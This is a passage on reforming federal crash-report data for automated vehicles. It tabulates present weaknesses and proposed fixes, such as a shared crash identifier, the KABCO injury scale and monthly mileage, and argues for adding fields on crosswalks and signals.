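Reading narratives by hand can't continue for long. Teoh and colleagues note that a similar federal analysis, which ran only six months later than theirs, had nearly 50 percent more incidents. They want researchers to be able to download the latest file and get results immediately, as they can with federal databases of human-driven crashes, and propose specific changes.

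| Present weakness | Proposed change |
|---|---|
| Several records for one crash | Mark the most complete record and give all reports of the crash the same identifier |
| Redacted narratives | Give guidance on redaction and forbid companies to black out a whole narrative |
| Vague phrases such as "minor damage" | Use standard codes, such as scratched bumper, broken glass or damaged sensor |
| Crash type found only in the narrative | Use the codes from federal databases of human-driven crashes |
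| Automation recorded for the last 30 seconds | Record who or what was driving just before impact, and separate remote driving from remote advice |
| An injury scale that matches no other | Use KABCO, the scale in police reports, which runs from no injury to death |
| No mileage | Require monthly miles by location, with driverless miles separate |

They also ask states to record the coordinates of every police-reported crash, which would make it easier to compare robotaxis with human drivers on the same streets.

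These changes would make crash rates quicker to calculate and easier to trust, but they would do little to answer questions about crosswalks and signals, because none of them adds a field for either. Alam and colleagues propose more relevant fields, covering lane position, relative motion, the layout of the intersection and any change of control between the system and a person, but they leave out the colour of the light. Adding fields for where the pedestrian was crossing, what signal each party had and whether the automated vehicle was yielding would cover the main gaps. The operator could fill them in from the vehicle's recordings within minutes.

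Adding fields to the report form would not guarantee correct data. The federal report has a field for the automated vehicle's speed before the crash, and it was blank in only 2 of the 736 crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied. But in the report on the crash involving a child in Santa Monica, that field contained the speed after hard braking. Each new field would need a definition precise enough that two companies would fill it in the same way.

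NHTSA would have to add any new field. California now takes the federal report's text in place of its own form, so the field would appear in both records.
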